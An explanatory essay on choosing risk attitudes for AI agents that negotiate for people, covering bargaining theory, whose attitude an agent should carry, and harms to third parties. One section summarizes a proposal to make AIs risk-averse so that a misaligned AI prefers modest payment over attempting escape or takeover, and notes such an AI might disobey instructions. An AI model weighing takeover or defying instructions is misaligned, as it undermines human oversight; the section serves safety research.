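# What risk attitudes to give AI agents that negotiate for people

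## AI agents that bargain for people, and what a risk attitude is

An AI negotiating agent is a computer program, nowadays usually a large language model with tools, that makes and answers offers for a principal, who may be a person, a firm or a state. The other side, human or software, is the counterpart. Anyone who pushes for better terms risks ending the talks with no deal. How much of that risk to take for a given improvement depends on one's attitude to risk. People who bargain for themselves decide this as they go, often without noticing, but people who send an agent have to decide it beforehand or accept whatever the agent happens to do.

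### What the principal hands over

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees, in which copies of its Claude models did all the buying and selling. As Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes it, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they would pay and how their agent should behave. The agents then started trading with a budget of $100 each. One of them wanted a bicycle, and announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike, in need of some repair, for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they closed there. Neither agent checked with its person first, in this deal or in any of the 186 that the market produced. (Anthropic adds that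 it does not think real deployments should work this way.)

The buyer in that exchange let the agent decide what to offer first, how much to concede and when, whether to walk away and whether to accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, points out that once firms authorize agents to make these decisions, the agents' choices directly determine the contract terms and who gains what. Automation also lets a firm bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, so a systematic error by the agent is repeated with all of them.

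*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal agents, gives a different list of what the user hands over: authority to bind the user, private information, and a stake in the outcome. American agency law already has matching duties, which require an agent to act loyally, stay within its actual authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. The bicycle buyer's agent failed to keep a confidence when it published its spending limit before anyone had made an offer.

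A short interview gives an agent little knowledge of what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up with secondhand books, employees chatted with Claude for five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to this missing information rather than to bad trading. Five minutes would probably reveal no more about how someone feels about losing a deal, which few people could put into numbers anyway.

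PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts while companies are still working out how much authority to give software. Individuals seem more reluctant. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. Participants preferred an AI that only advised them, but the groups gained most in total when they could delegate to an AI.

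The developers have not settled the terms of the handover either. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case without disregarding the other side, according to a Financial Times report that Colliander (2026) relays in Swedish in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that the company is considering how often an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic has also explored having the user supply a signed document that confirms the task and the rules. Such a document is one form of mandate, which is the set of instructions and limits under which a delegate acts, including which decisions it must refer back to the person it represents.

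### The high-stakes case

A more ambitious proposal is to use AI delegates in disputes between large organizations or between states, where failures by human negotiators now do great harm. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought (2026), describes one version. Each party talks openly to its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about whatever it is most unsure of. The delegates communicate only through a neutral mediating system, which is run by a trusted third party or, when the stakes are high enough, secured by cryptography and open code. The mediator can receive one side's secrets without passing them to the other, and it searches for deals that all parties would think well of. Each delegate then brings its principal a proposal and an analysis of why getting more would be difficult.

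During the talks, a delegate consults its principal when a matter is important enough and the delegate is not confident that it can predict the principal's view. This arrangement is much safer than the Anthropic market because the principal has final approval. It protects less well against breakdown, because the principal can veto a bad proposal but has nothing to review if the delegate pushes too hard and the other side leaves. Somebody also has to set the thresholds for consulting the principal, which partly take the place of a risk attitude.

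Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a system reliably serve a principal's real interests rather than please them in the short term. Impossibility theorems also guarantee that a party will sometimes benefit from misstating its position, even to a perfectly neutral mediator, unless the parties give up many good deals. For example, a buyer who understates what the goods are worth to them gets a better price if the deal still goes through. Forethought hopes to make such lies rarely worthwhile, or at least to make it hard to tell when they are. It also warns that tools for confidential agreement would help price-fixers and coup plotters. It suggests starting with low-stakes uses, such as having delegates negotiate the office thermostat setting.

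Bargaining may be the easier part. A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls negotiation by agents "surprisingly feasible" now that language models have gone, in a few years, from barely following a conversation to negotiating, carrying out and enforcing agreements.

### Surplus, reservation values and utility

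In the bicycle sale, the *disagreement point* is what each side has if there is no deal, which is the old bike for the seller and the money for the buyer. A side's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. This can differ from a budget, since someone with $100 to spend may still think no old bike is worth more than $60. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 or more and the buyer would have paid the full $100. Any price in between then leaves both sides better off than no deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) writes the minimum condition, known as individual rationality, as *v*ᵢ(deal) ≥ *v*ᵢ(no deal) for every party *i*.

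The *surplus* is what the two sides together gain from a deal compared with no deal, here $70. A price of $65 splits it evenly, $35 each. In a parallel run of the same market, a weaker Claude model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, which on these assumptions gives the seller $8 and the buyer $62. A bad price moves surplus from one side to the other, but if the negotiation breaks down, neither side gets any.

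A simpler example is easier to work with for most purposes. Two sides have 100 units to divide, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. The disagreement point is therefore zero for each side, and the surplus is all 100 units.

A *utility function* is a rule that turns outcomes into numbers whose average the agent tries to maximize. Its curvature expresses the attitude to risk. Take a cautious principal whose utility is the square root of the amount received, so that 100 units count for 10, 25 units for 5 and nothing for 0. Offer this principal an even chance of 100 or nothing. The average number of units is 50, but the average utility is

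½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5,

and the sure amount with a utility of 5 is 25 units. That sure amount is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. A *risk-neutral* principal, with utility equal to the amount itself, would put it at 50. A *risk-averse* one puts it below 50, and a *risk-seeking* one above.

Economists mostly use two families of curve for risk aversion:

- Constant absolute risk aversion, *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*) with *a* > 0: adding the same sum to every outcome changes no choices.
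- Constant relative risk aversion, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*) with *r* > 0, or log *x* when *r* = 1: multiplying every outcome by the same factor changes no choices.

The square root belongs to the relative family, with *r* = ½. Choosing *a* at about 0.024 gives a principal with the absolute form who also values the 100-unit gamble at exactly 25. But for an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, the square-root principal would want 250, while the other would accept about 28. If a designer fits an agent's curve to small deals, the agent can therefore behave very strangely on large ones.

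The effect of the curve also depends on what it applies to. The example assumes that the principal owns nothing else. If the same person has 100 units in the bank and the square root applies to their total holdings, the original gamble is worth about 46 to them instead of 25. Someone can therefore be cautious about their livelihood and close to risk-neutral about a bicycle without being inconsistent.

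### Three things that people call a risk attitude

The question "How much risk should the agent take?" can mean at least three things, and each needs a separate answer.

The risk attitude that matters most in bargaining is willingness to run *breakdown risk*, the chance that the negotiation ends without a deal. Suppose the counterpart has offered 40 of the 100 units, and the agent is considering holding out for 60. A risk-neutral principal should want it to hold out if the chance of losing the deal is below one in three, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. For the square-root principal, the limit is 1 − √40/√60, or about 18%. This is the main reason that cautious bargainers tend to get less of the surplus, all else equal.

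*Terms risk* is uncertainty about what an agreed deal will be worth. In Anthropic's market, one employee ended up with a second snowboard identical to the one he already had, even though the negotiation had gone well. Buyers of untested machinery and firms that sign vague service contracts take the same kind of risk, usually with more at stake.

A single setting for "caution" cannot cover both, because they can call for opposite behavior. Suppose the counterpart offers a contract that is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, and the agent could insist on a guaranteed 50 instead, at some risk that the counterpart leaves. A risk-neutral principal gains nothing from the guarantee and should run no breakdown risk to get it. The square-root principal values the original contract at only 25, and should accept up to a 29% chance of breakdown to replace it with the guarantee. Here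 the more cautious principal should push harder. An agent instructed only to "play it safe" therefore can't know whether to sign quickly or hold out for a warranty.

The remaining sense concerns the AI's own resources. One participant told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. An AI's willingness to gamble with things that are in some sense its own is separate from its willingness to gamble with its principal's deal, and a designer could set the two differently.

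### Why fairness and commitment belong to the same decision

The risk of breakdown depends on more than the agent's utility function. Most negotiators, human or artificial, also have a *fairness norm*, a rule for what counts as an acceptable division, such as an equal split. An agent that refuses anything under half will turn down 45 units out of 100 and may end up with nothing, even if the utility function in its mandate is very cautious.

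Giving both sides the same fairness norm does not help much. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an agent with limits on what it may accept, such as a spending cap or a minimum gain. The agents see different evidence about what the goods are worth to the buyer. Each applies its fairness rule to its own estimate, and identical rules can then rule out every price. Suppose, for illustration, that the goods cost the seller 20, and that the seller's agent thinks they are worth 100 to the buyer while the buyer's agent thinks 70. Splitting the gains equally means a price of 60 to the seller's agent and 45 to the buyer's. If neither will accept less than what it considers half the gains, there is no trade, although by the buyer's own estimate any price between 20 and 70 would benefit both. An agent with a strict norm and an uncertain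 estimate therefore runs a substantial risk of breakdown, whether or not anyone chose that risk.

*Commitment* raises the same difficulty more acutely. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, made to influence the other side. If an agent can prove that it will never take less than 60%, a sensible counterpart settles for 40%. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Both may do so, and their demands then add up to 120%. After that, their risk attitudes no longer affect the outcome, because they took all the risk when they committed.

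Whether to take that gamble does depend on the utility function. Suppose that two uncommitted agents would split the 100 units equally, and that an uncommitted agent facing a committed one gets 40. Locking in 60 is then worthwhile for a risk-neutral principal if the chance that the other side is doing the same is below 20%, and for the square-root principal if that chance is below 10%. If a mandate allows commitments but doesn't state the principal's attitude to risk, the agent can't tell which limit applies.

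## Deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should carry

Whoever writes an attitude to risk into an agent's mandate first has to decide whose attitude it should be. It could be the principal's, which seems the obvious choice, or that of the company running the agent, which may serve thousands of principals at once and sees their results as a total. It is often unclear on whose behalf an artificial agent makes decisions, which Thoma (2022) calls the *moral proxy problem* in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

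### One client or a thousand

The agent may stand in for an individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many agents together. For some design choices, whom it represents makes little difference. If self-driving cars can prevent traffic jams by coordinating, each owner gains and the regulator is happy too. Thoma argues that it matters for risk, because the user and designer can both be reasonable and still want opposite things.

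Her main example is a computer that must send a rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer must fix the choice for 100 such emergencies, each independent of the others. The safe rule saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the safe rule now looks hard to defend.

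The same thing happens in bargaining. Suppose 1,000 clients each have an offer of 40 units, and holding out gives each an equal chance of 100 units or no deal. A client with the square-root utility from the previous section values the gamble at 25 units, and so takes the 40. The designer looks at the total across all clients, which is 40,000 if they all accept and about 50,000 if they all hold out. The standard deviation of the total from holding out is 50 × √1,000, or about 1,600, so the chance of ending up below 40,000 is less than one in a billion, and the designer prefers the gambles.

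About 500 of the clients would then get nothing. If the designer pooled the proceeds and split them equally, each client would get about 50, and even cautious clients should be pleased. Without pooling, the designer's decision doesn't improve any particular client's odds, and Thoma accepts that a risk-averse client would not endorse it.

It also matters why the clients are cautious. Thoma uses lives in her example because each life counts equally, however many the team has already saved. Money is usually different, since the first 40 units may do a client more good than the next 60. If the square root measures that good, a designer who cares about the clients should add up square roots instead of units. Accepting then scores 1,000 × √40, or about 6,300, and gambling about 5,000, so the designer and the clients both prefer accepting. They disagree only if the clients value every unit equally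 and still dislike the gamble, which Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. She points out that AI agents are normally built to maximize the average of a specified goal, which leaves no room for pure risk aversion. Such agents therefore follow the designer's attitude to risk, mostly without anybody having argued that they should.

A designer who cites large numbers in favor of bolder agents should therefore have to say who receives the total. Sometimes the principal does, as when a firm negotiates all 1,000 contracts for itself. If the firm's utility is the square root of the combined proceeds, it would value the gambles together at about 49,990. Its agents should act almost risk-neutrally in each negotiation, although the firm has the same utility function as the cautious clients.

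Automation may put more people in that position. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) notes that many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a toss, and a hundred independent tosses lose money overall only about 7% of the time. Someone who used to make one deal themselves, and now has an agent that makes a hundred small ones, has a good reason to become bolder about each.

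### When the gambles do not average out

All of this depends on the gambles being independent, and they may well not be if every client uses the same model. A model that overestimates how long counterparts will wait makes that mistake for everybody. If the correlation between any two of the 1,000 gambles is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

50 × √(1,000 × (1 + 999ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that gambling brings in less than 40,000 |
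|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | under one in a billion |
| 0.01 | 5,200 | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 15,900 | about 26% |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50% |

(The two middle rows assume that the total roughly follows a bell curve.)

A seemingly negligible correlation of 0.01 is what you get if all the clients share one true success rate and the designer's estimate of that rate is typically off by five percentage points. For a new model facing unfamiliar counterparts, an error of that size seems optimistic. Adding more clients doesn't help much, since the shared part of the error grows in proportion to their number. At a correlation of 1, the designer faces one client's gamble multiplied by a thousand, and a cautious designer should take the 40,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention trouble of this kind that has already occurred in financial markets, where flash crashes have hit markets dominated by fast, numerous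 and often correlated trading programs.

Averaging also fails when the negotiation happens only once. Thoma similarly limits her argument about conflict between user and designer to choices that are rare and high-stakes for the user but common for the designer. Talks to end a particular war are rare for everyone. A designer could add up results across unrelated disputes, but a country whose talks have collapsed gets nothing from a settlement somewhere else. In such cases I see no good argument for risk-neutrality based on large numbers, and the attitude to risk has to come from the parties or from the people who would suffer if the talks failed.

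### Following the user, within limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, begin with the user's own attitude to risk. Most people are not risk-neutral. In one set of experiments they review, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 6% to 15% were risk-seeking. A risk-neutral agent could therefore know exactly what its user wants and still keep doing things the user dislikes.

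They describe two ways to design an agent. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to get results, so its developer sets the attitude, perhaps offering several versions. The choice depends partly on whether people care about the risks themselves or only about the outcomes. For example, a financial adviser might stake a cautious client's retirement savings on one very risky bet and win. The client has lost nothing if he cares only about money, but if he minds the risk itself, the adviser has harmed him even though the bet paid off.

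An agent that negotiates for someone looks much more like a proxy than a tool, because the other side treats its offers as that person's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues count attorneys as representatives, and they think deference to the user is the most plausible rule for AI representatives.

A developer can limit deference to the user without imposing one attitude on everyone. It can rule out unreasonable attitudes, allow partial adjustments to a default, or vary the attitude with the stakes. The aim is to avoid both recklessness and negligence, which the law distinguishes. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. By the same standard, a developer that sells a "bold" negotiator without testing how often it loses deals is negligent. One that knows the agent will probably lose its user's house sale, and offers the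 setting anyway, may be reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues give no general threshold because it depends on the stakes and the domain.

Asking the user to approve each step does not necessarily relieve the developer of responsibility. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after alerting its human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the operator. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval means little unless the user has the time and information to give it properly. By that standard, approval would mean little from a user who gets ten seconds to consider a final offer.

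If the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, one option is to follow the philosopher Lara Buchak, who proposes choosing as if the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule counts the harm of a loss but ignores the harm of missing a gain, and so assumes the risk aversion it is supposed to justify.

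I think their objection is especially strong in bargaining, where the surplus an overcautious agent gives up goes to the other side. Buchak's rule is also ambiguous here, since caution about talks breaking down and caution about getting bad terms can require opposite choices. A default would have to treat the two risks separately.

Letting users choose from a menu of agents with different attitudes to risk avoids some of this guesswork. Clatterbuck and colleagues base the idea on investment funds, and reproduce a comparison of three portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Developers of negotiating agents could publish, for each agent, the share of talks that fail and the average terms of those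 that succeed. Users could then choose without having to quantify their attitude to risk, which is hard to do reliably.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, takes a firmer position on critical domains such as medicine and defense. She argues that no attitude to risk is "right" in the way a fact can be, so the system has to match the person who makes the decision. She measures the attitude by −*U*″(*x*)/*U*′(*x*), the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. This measure is constant for an exponential utility function, while for a square-root function it is 1/(2*x*), which falls as the principal gets richer.

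Paté-Cornell describes a medical case in which an AI system recommended a surgical test after a slightly unclear mammogram and a negative needle biopsy. The patient was less risk-averse than the system and refused. The case shows why users need to be able to separate an AI's factual estimates from the preferences built into its advice. Paté-Cornell notes that the patient was still free of cancer 25 years later, but this is weak evidence that her attitude to risk was the better one, because bad gambles often turn out well. She also had a second opinion and knew things about her health that the system did not.

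Paté-Cornell's military case is closer to high-stakes negotiation. After an attack, a commander may want to delay the response to give diplomacy a chance, while an automatic system might strike back at once. She insists that commanders must be able to stop such systems, though she concedes that this could make the systems vulnerable and less effective. In her sailing example, a skipper's attitude to risk may change during a race. A negotiator's may well change during the talks too, so a mandate that sets the attitude at the start needs a way to revise it.

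### Risks to people who did not choose the delegate

The patient bore most of the consequences of her own decision. The commander does not, and neither do many negotiators. Suppose that a risk-neutral rail company faces the earlier choice between taking 40 units and holding out for 60, where the limit was a one-in-three chance of breakdown. If a breakdown means a strike that costs passengers 50 units, and the agent counts that cost in full, the highest acceptable chance *p* solves

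(1 − *p*) × 60 − *p* × 50 = 40,

which gives about 18%. By coincidence, this is also the limit for a square-root company that ignores its passengers completely.

A more cautious agent doesn't automatically protect outsiders. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely averse to being late, and whose self-driving car therefore goes 30 mph over the speed limit. The car's caution about lateness endangers everyone else. Similarly, an agent strongly averse to negotiations breaking down might quickly agree to a deal that shifts the burden onto a third party. The mandate should count harms to outsiders against a deal or prohibit them, whatever the principal's attitude to risk.

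Principals may not want to include them, so developers' duties to society matter here. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry about users who deliberately expose others to unreasonable risk, and about effects that no single user intends. If many risk-seeking agents enter a market, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks or stay out. They compare this to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, so that careful drivers have to speed to keep up. They also quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Rail passengers might accept an occasional strike under that condition, but it is harder to see how civilians in a war zone could accept a delegate that risks a ceasefire to get slightly better terms.

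Adding up the harm to outsiders leaves out how it is distributed among them. Thoma mentions a standard objection to maximizing averages: if one of two people must suffer a harm, the average is the same whether you pick the victim or toss a coin, though the coin seems fairer. A mandate that penalizes an agent only for the total harm to outsiders would let it put all of that harm on the same group every time.

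### Principals who disagree among themselves

A firm, a union or a government contains people with different attitudes to risk. Paté-Cornell says that an AI system advising a group needs a common attitude, but does not explain how to find one. Buchak would defer to the most risk-averse member whose attitude is still reasonable.

If the members can compensate each other, they can often do better than that. Suppose two partners split everything equally and must choose between 80 units for sure and an even chance of 200 or nothing. The square-root partner wants the sure deal, and the risk-neutral partner wants the gamble. They could take the gamble, with the risk-neutral partner guaranteeing the other 45 units and keeping the rest. The square-root partner then gets 45 for sure instead of 40, and the risk-neutral partner averages 55 instead of 40. If the risk-neutral partner has enough reserves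 to honor that guarantee, the partnership can let its agent negotiate as if it were risk-neutral.

Thoma's best argument for having agents follow each individual's attitude to risk is that designers and governments should not impose one view where reasonable people differ, and that separate settings let each person decide. A joint negotiation has only one outcome, so the group can't use separate settings and has to decide by a vote or through whoever has authority. People who disagree about the risk of a war, for example, can't usually settle the matter with side payments.

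The delegate can still tell when the partners' disagreement matters. If the alternative is an even chance of 100 each, the cautious partner would accept any sure offer above 25 and the risk-neutral partner any above 50. Both would reject 20 and accept 60. A mandate could let the agent act alone on offers where the partners agree and require it to refer offers between 25 and 50 back to them.

### Caution about the agent's own resources

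The agent's attitude to risk with its own resources is a separate matter, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making the agent very cautious with them. The concern is that an AI could end up with goals its developers never intended. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate. But a risk-neutral AI that saw an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment.

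Forethought therefore recommends training AIs toward the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and *α* is 0.01 in the main example. This is the constant-absolute form from the previous section with 1 added. Its utility never exceeds 1, so the AI would hardly care about the difference between a few thousand dollars and everything there is. Suppose that it sees a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance that its developers would actually pay a promised sum *x*. If the takeover fails or the developers break their promise, it gets nothing. The AI then cooperates if

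0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.50,

which means that *x* must be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

More caution is not always better. At *α* = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than have a 51% chance of $394.

This utility function would serve most principals badly if the agent applied it to their deals. With constant absolute risk aversion, the certainty equivalent of 1,000 independent gambles is 1,000 times that of one. A designer with the exponential utility from the previous section, who values one client's gamble at 25, would value all 1,000 at 25,000 and accept the 40,000 instead, even though the odds favor gambling by a billion to one. Forethought considers this scaling an advantage for the AI's own wealth, because the AI can't reason itself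 back to risk-neutrality by thinking about the long run.

The two attitudes can coexist because what the agent earns need not be proportional to what the principal gains. Suppose that a delegate with *α* = 0.01 gets a commission of $1 per unit, and must choose between 40 units for sure and an even chance of 100. The sure deal has a utility of 0.330 to the agent and the gamble 0.316, so it takes the 40, against the wishes of a risk-neutral principal. Now let the principal pay a sum *P* for a gain of *x* units such that

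1 − *e*^(−0.01*P*) = 0.005*x*.

The agent gets about $22 for 40 units and $69 for 100. Its utility is 0.20 for the sure deal and 0.25 for the gamble, so it gambles, although it is as cautious about its own money as before. A square-root principal could pay about $38 and $69 instead, and the agent would take the 40. Forethought derives a payment rule of this kind for use in training, and points out that hedge funds already do something similar by designing bonuses that make traders bolder with the fund's money, since most traders are cautious about their own wealth.

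This works only if the AI cares about being paid and the principal can tell what the deal was worth. Forethought suggests audits or delayed payment where results are hard to judge. Few if any agents negotiate for pay today, so the compatibility is theoretical for now.

One objection is that outsiders could also bribe an agent that can be bought for so little money. Forethought replies that a very risk-averse AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger, whose offer might be a test. I find this less reassuring in a negotiation, where the counterpart is already in contact with the agent and might be able to pay at once, which could eliminate the developer's advantage in credibility.

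Caution learned on small bets also may not carry over to a real chance of taking power. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and reports early experiments in which the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to enormous stakes. It acknowledges that any such test is still hugely different from a real takeover, and that payment would not restrain an AI that was practically certain of succeeding. It hopes to get useful safety work from weaker AIs first.

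For high-stakes talks, the most important objection is that an AI with this utility function cares so much about the worst outcomes that it might disobey any instruction that made them even slightly more likely. Forethought answers that paying the AI would make it more willing to obey, because it could use its pay to soften a catastrophe. If it were more than 90% sure that it could receive and spend its pay even in a catastrophe, it would tolerate an instruction that multiplied the risk by about ten. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Forethought admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and advises companies to combine risk aversion with following instructions within limits rather than with unrestricted pursuit of human welfare. An AI delegate in peace talks could face this problem, since an order to hold firm may multiply a very small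 risk of war many times over.

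## Calculating what caution costs in a negotiation

Economists have calculated how much of the surplus a cautious bargainer should expect to lose to a bolder one. Most of their models start from a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Under this rule, the two sides choose the division that maximizes

[*u*₁(deal) − *u*₁(no deal)] × [*u*₂(deal) − *u*₂(no deal)],

the product of what each side gains in utility.

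In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) set out the four conditions from which Nash derived the product rule. No feasible deal should be better for both sides than the chosen one. Sides in identical positions should get the same. The chosen deal should not change when deals the sides would not have chosen are removed, or when a side's utility is measured on a different scale. Only the product rule meets all four.

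Two principals again have 100 units to split, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral and the other has the square-root utility. If the cautious one gets *y*, the product of their utilities is (100 − *y*) × √*y*. Setting its derivative to zero gives 100 − *y* = 2*y*, so the cautious side gets 33.3 units and the neutral side 66.7. Two neutral sides would split the units evenly, and so would two square-root sides. In Nash's model, then, square-root caution shifts 16.7 units from a principal to either kind of counterpart. The principal's share falls from 50 to 33.3 against a neutral side, and from 66.7 to 50 against a square-root one.

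The loss grows with *r*, the measure of relative risk aversion. Against a risk-neutral counterpart, a principal with *r* below 1 gets a share of (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). That share is one-third when *r* is ½, as with a square-root utility function, and about 9% when *r* is 0.9.

The reason lies in how much risk of breakdown each side would accept to gain one more unit. At an even split, the neutral side would accept a 2% chance of breakdown to go from 50 to 51, and the cautious side only 1%, so the neutral side can push harder. When the neutral side gets 66.7 and the cautious side 33.3, both would accept about 1.5%. Volij and Winter describe a later definition of Nash's solution that uses this comparison directly. Under that definition, if one side would run some risk of breakdown to get a different deal, the other would run the same risk to keep the current one.

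Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981, and *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it. The result is that if one bargainer is more risk-averse than another about every gamble, any opponent would do better against the more risk-averse one. This also holds under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get from any deal. That rule would give the square-root principal 38.2 units.

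The words "every gamble" matter because a principal can be more cautious about some gambles and still get a larger share. Suppose a principal is risk-neutral about amounts up to 20 units and has logarithmic utility above that. In choices among deals worth at least 20, this principal is more cautious than the square-root one. Nash's rule nevertheless gives them about 38 units against a neutral side instead of 33.3, because they are less afraid of getting nothing. Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer, there is another who is tougher against every opponent but more risk-averse about all gambles except those with very bad outcomes. To find out how much caution will reduce a principal's share, a designer therefore has to ask about gambles that include no deal at all. An estimate based on gambles between good deals and very good ones can be badly wrong.

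### Taking turns, with a chance of breakdown

Nash's rule leaves out how the sides reach their agreement. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process as a game in which the sides take turns making offers. The side that receives an offer can accept it or reject it and make a counteroffer. In his game, the sides want to settle because they are impatient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky later considered a version in which the talks have a fixed chance of ending for good after each rejection.

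Suppose that chance is 10%. Each side offers just enough for the other to prefer accepting to risking a counteroffer. If the cautious side gets *y* when the neutral side proposes, and *z* when it proposes itself, then

√*y* = 0.9 × √*z*

100 − *z* = 0.9 × (100 − *y*).

The solution is *y* = 29.9 and *z* = 36.9, so the side that goes first has an advantage. If the chance of breakdown falls to 1% per rejection, the two amounts become 33.0 and 33.7. As that chance approaches zero, both amounts approach Nash's 33.3. Volij and Winter note that this convergence holds generally for sides that maximize expected utility, whether impatience or the chance of breakdown drives them to settle.

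The first offer always succeeds in this game, so talks never break down, yet the possibility of a breakdown leaves the cautious side with a third less than it would get from an even split. Rasmusen (2020) similarly points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's model contains no actual risk, and that a "risk-averse" player in it is one for whom additional units lose value faster. One remedy under the model is to send a delegate bolder than the principal, if the counterpart can be convinced that the delegate is bolder.

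### One demand to an unknown counterpart

Now suppose the agent can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know the most the counterpart would concede. That limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A demand of *d* then succeeds with probability 1 − *d*/100.

A risk-neutral agent maximizes *d* × (1 − *d*/100) and demands 50. The square-root agent maximizes √*d* × (1 − *d*/100). This is the same product as in Nash's model, apart from a constant factor, so the answer is again 33.3.

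| Agent | Demand | Chance of a deal | Average result | Certainty equivalent for the square-root principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Square-root | 33.3 | 67% | 22.2 | 14.8 |

The cautious agent brings in 2.8 units less on average, but its principal is right to prefer it. Someone who compared the agents only by average results would choose the wrong one for this principal.

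The result matches Nash's product rule because that rule can be derived from two separate decisions of this kind, in which each side chooses a demand based on its beliefs about the other. Rasmusen credits Alvin Roth with the derivation, which dates from 1979. Its weakness is that the two sides' beliefs are inconsistent. A designer configuring a single agent can ignore this problem and needs only a reasonable estimate of how likely the counterpart is to accept each demand.

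In this example, caution reduces the average result by about a ninth. In Nash's model, the cautious side got a third less than an even split. One important difference between the games is that the counterpart here responds only to the demand, so it can't exploit the principal's caution. An agent that reveals its cautious mandate may therefore lose much more than one that keeps it private.

Caution also increases the two sides' combined gain here, which it couldn't do in Nash's model. If the counterpart's limit is what the deal is worth to it, and the agent's side has no costs, the two sides could together gain 50 units on average. They gain 37.5 with the neutral agent and 44.4 with the cautious one, because fewer deals fail when the agent is cautious.

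In Rasmusen's own model, both sides choose how tough to be, and being tougher increases a side's share but also the chance that the talks fail. In one example, the sides choose toughness levels *t*₁ and *t*₂ at the same time, the first side's share is *t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and the talks fail with probability (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/12. The table compares almost risk-neutral sides with cautious ones that have constant absolute risk aversion. A cautious side would value a 50% chance of 100 units at about 28, so it is nearly as cautious as the square-root principal.

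| Sides | First side's share of a deal | Chance of breakdown | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 50% | 50% | 25 and 25 |
| First cautious, second neutral | 44% | 44% | 25 and 31 |
| Both cautious | 50% | 37% | 32 and 32 |

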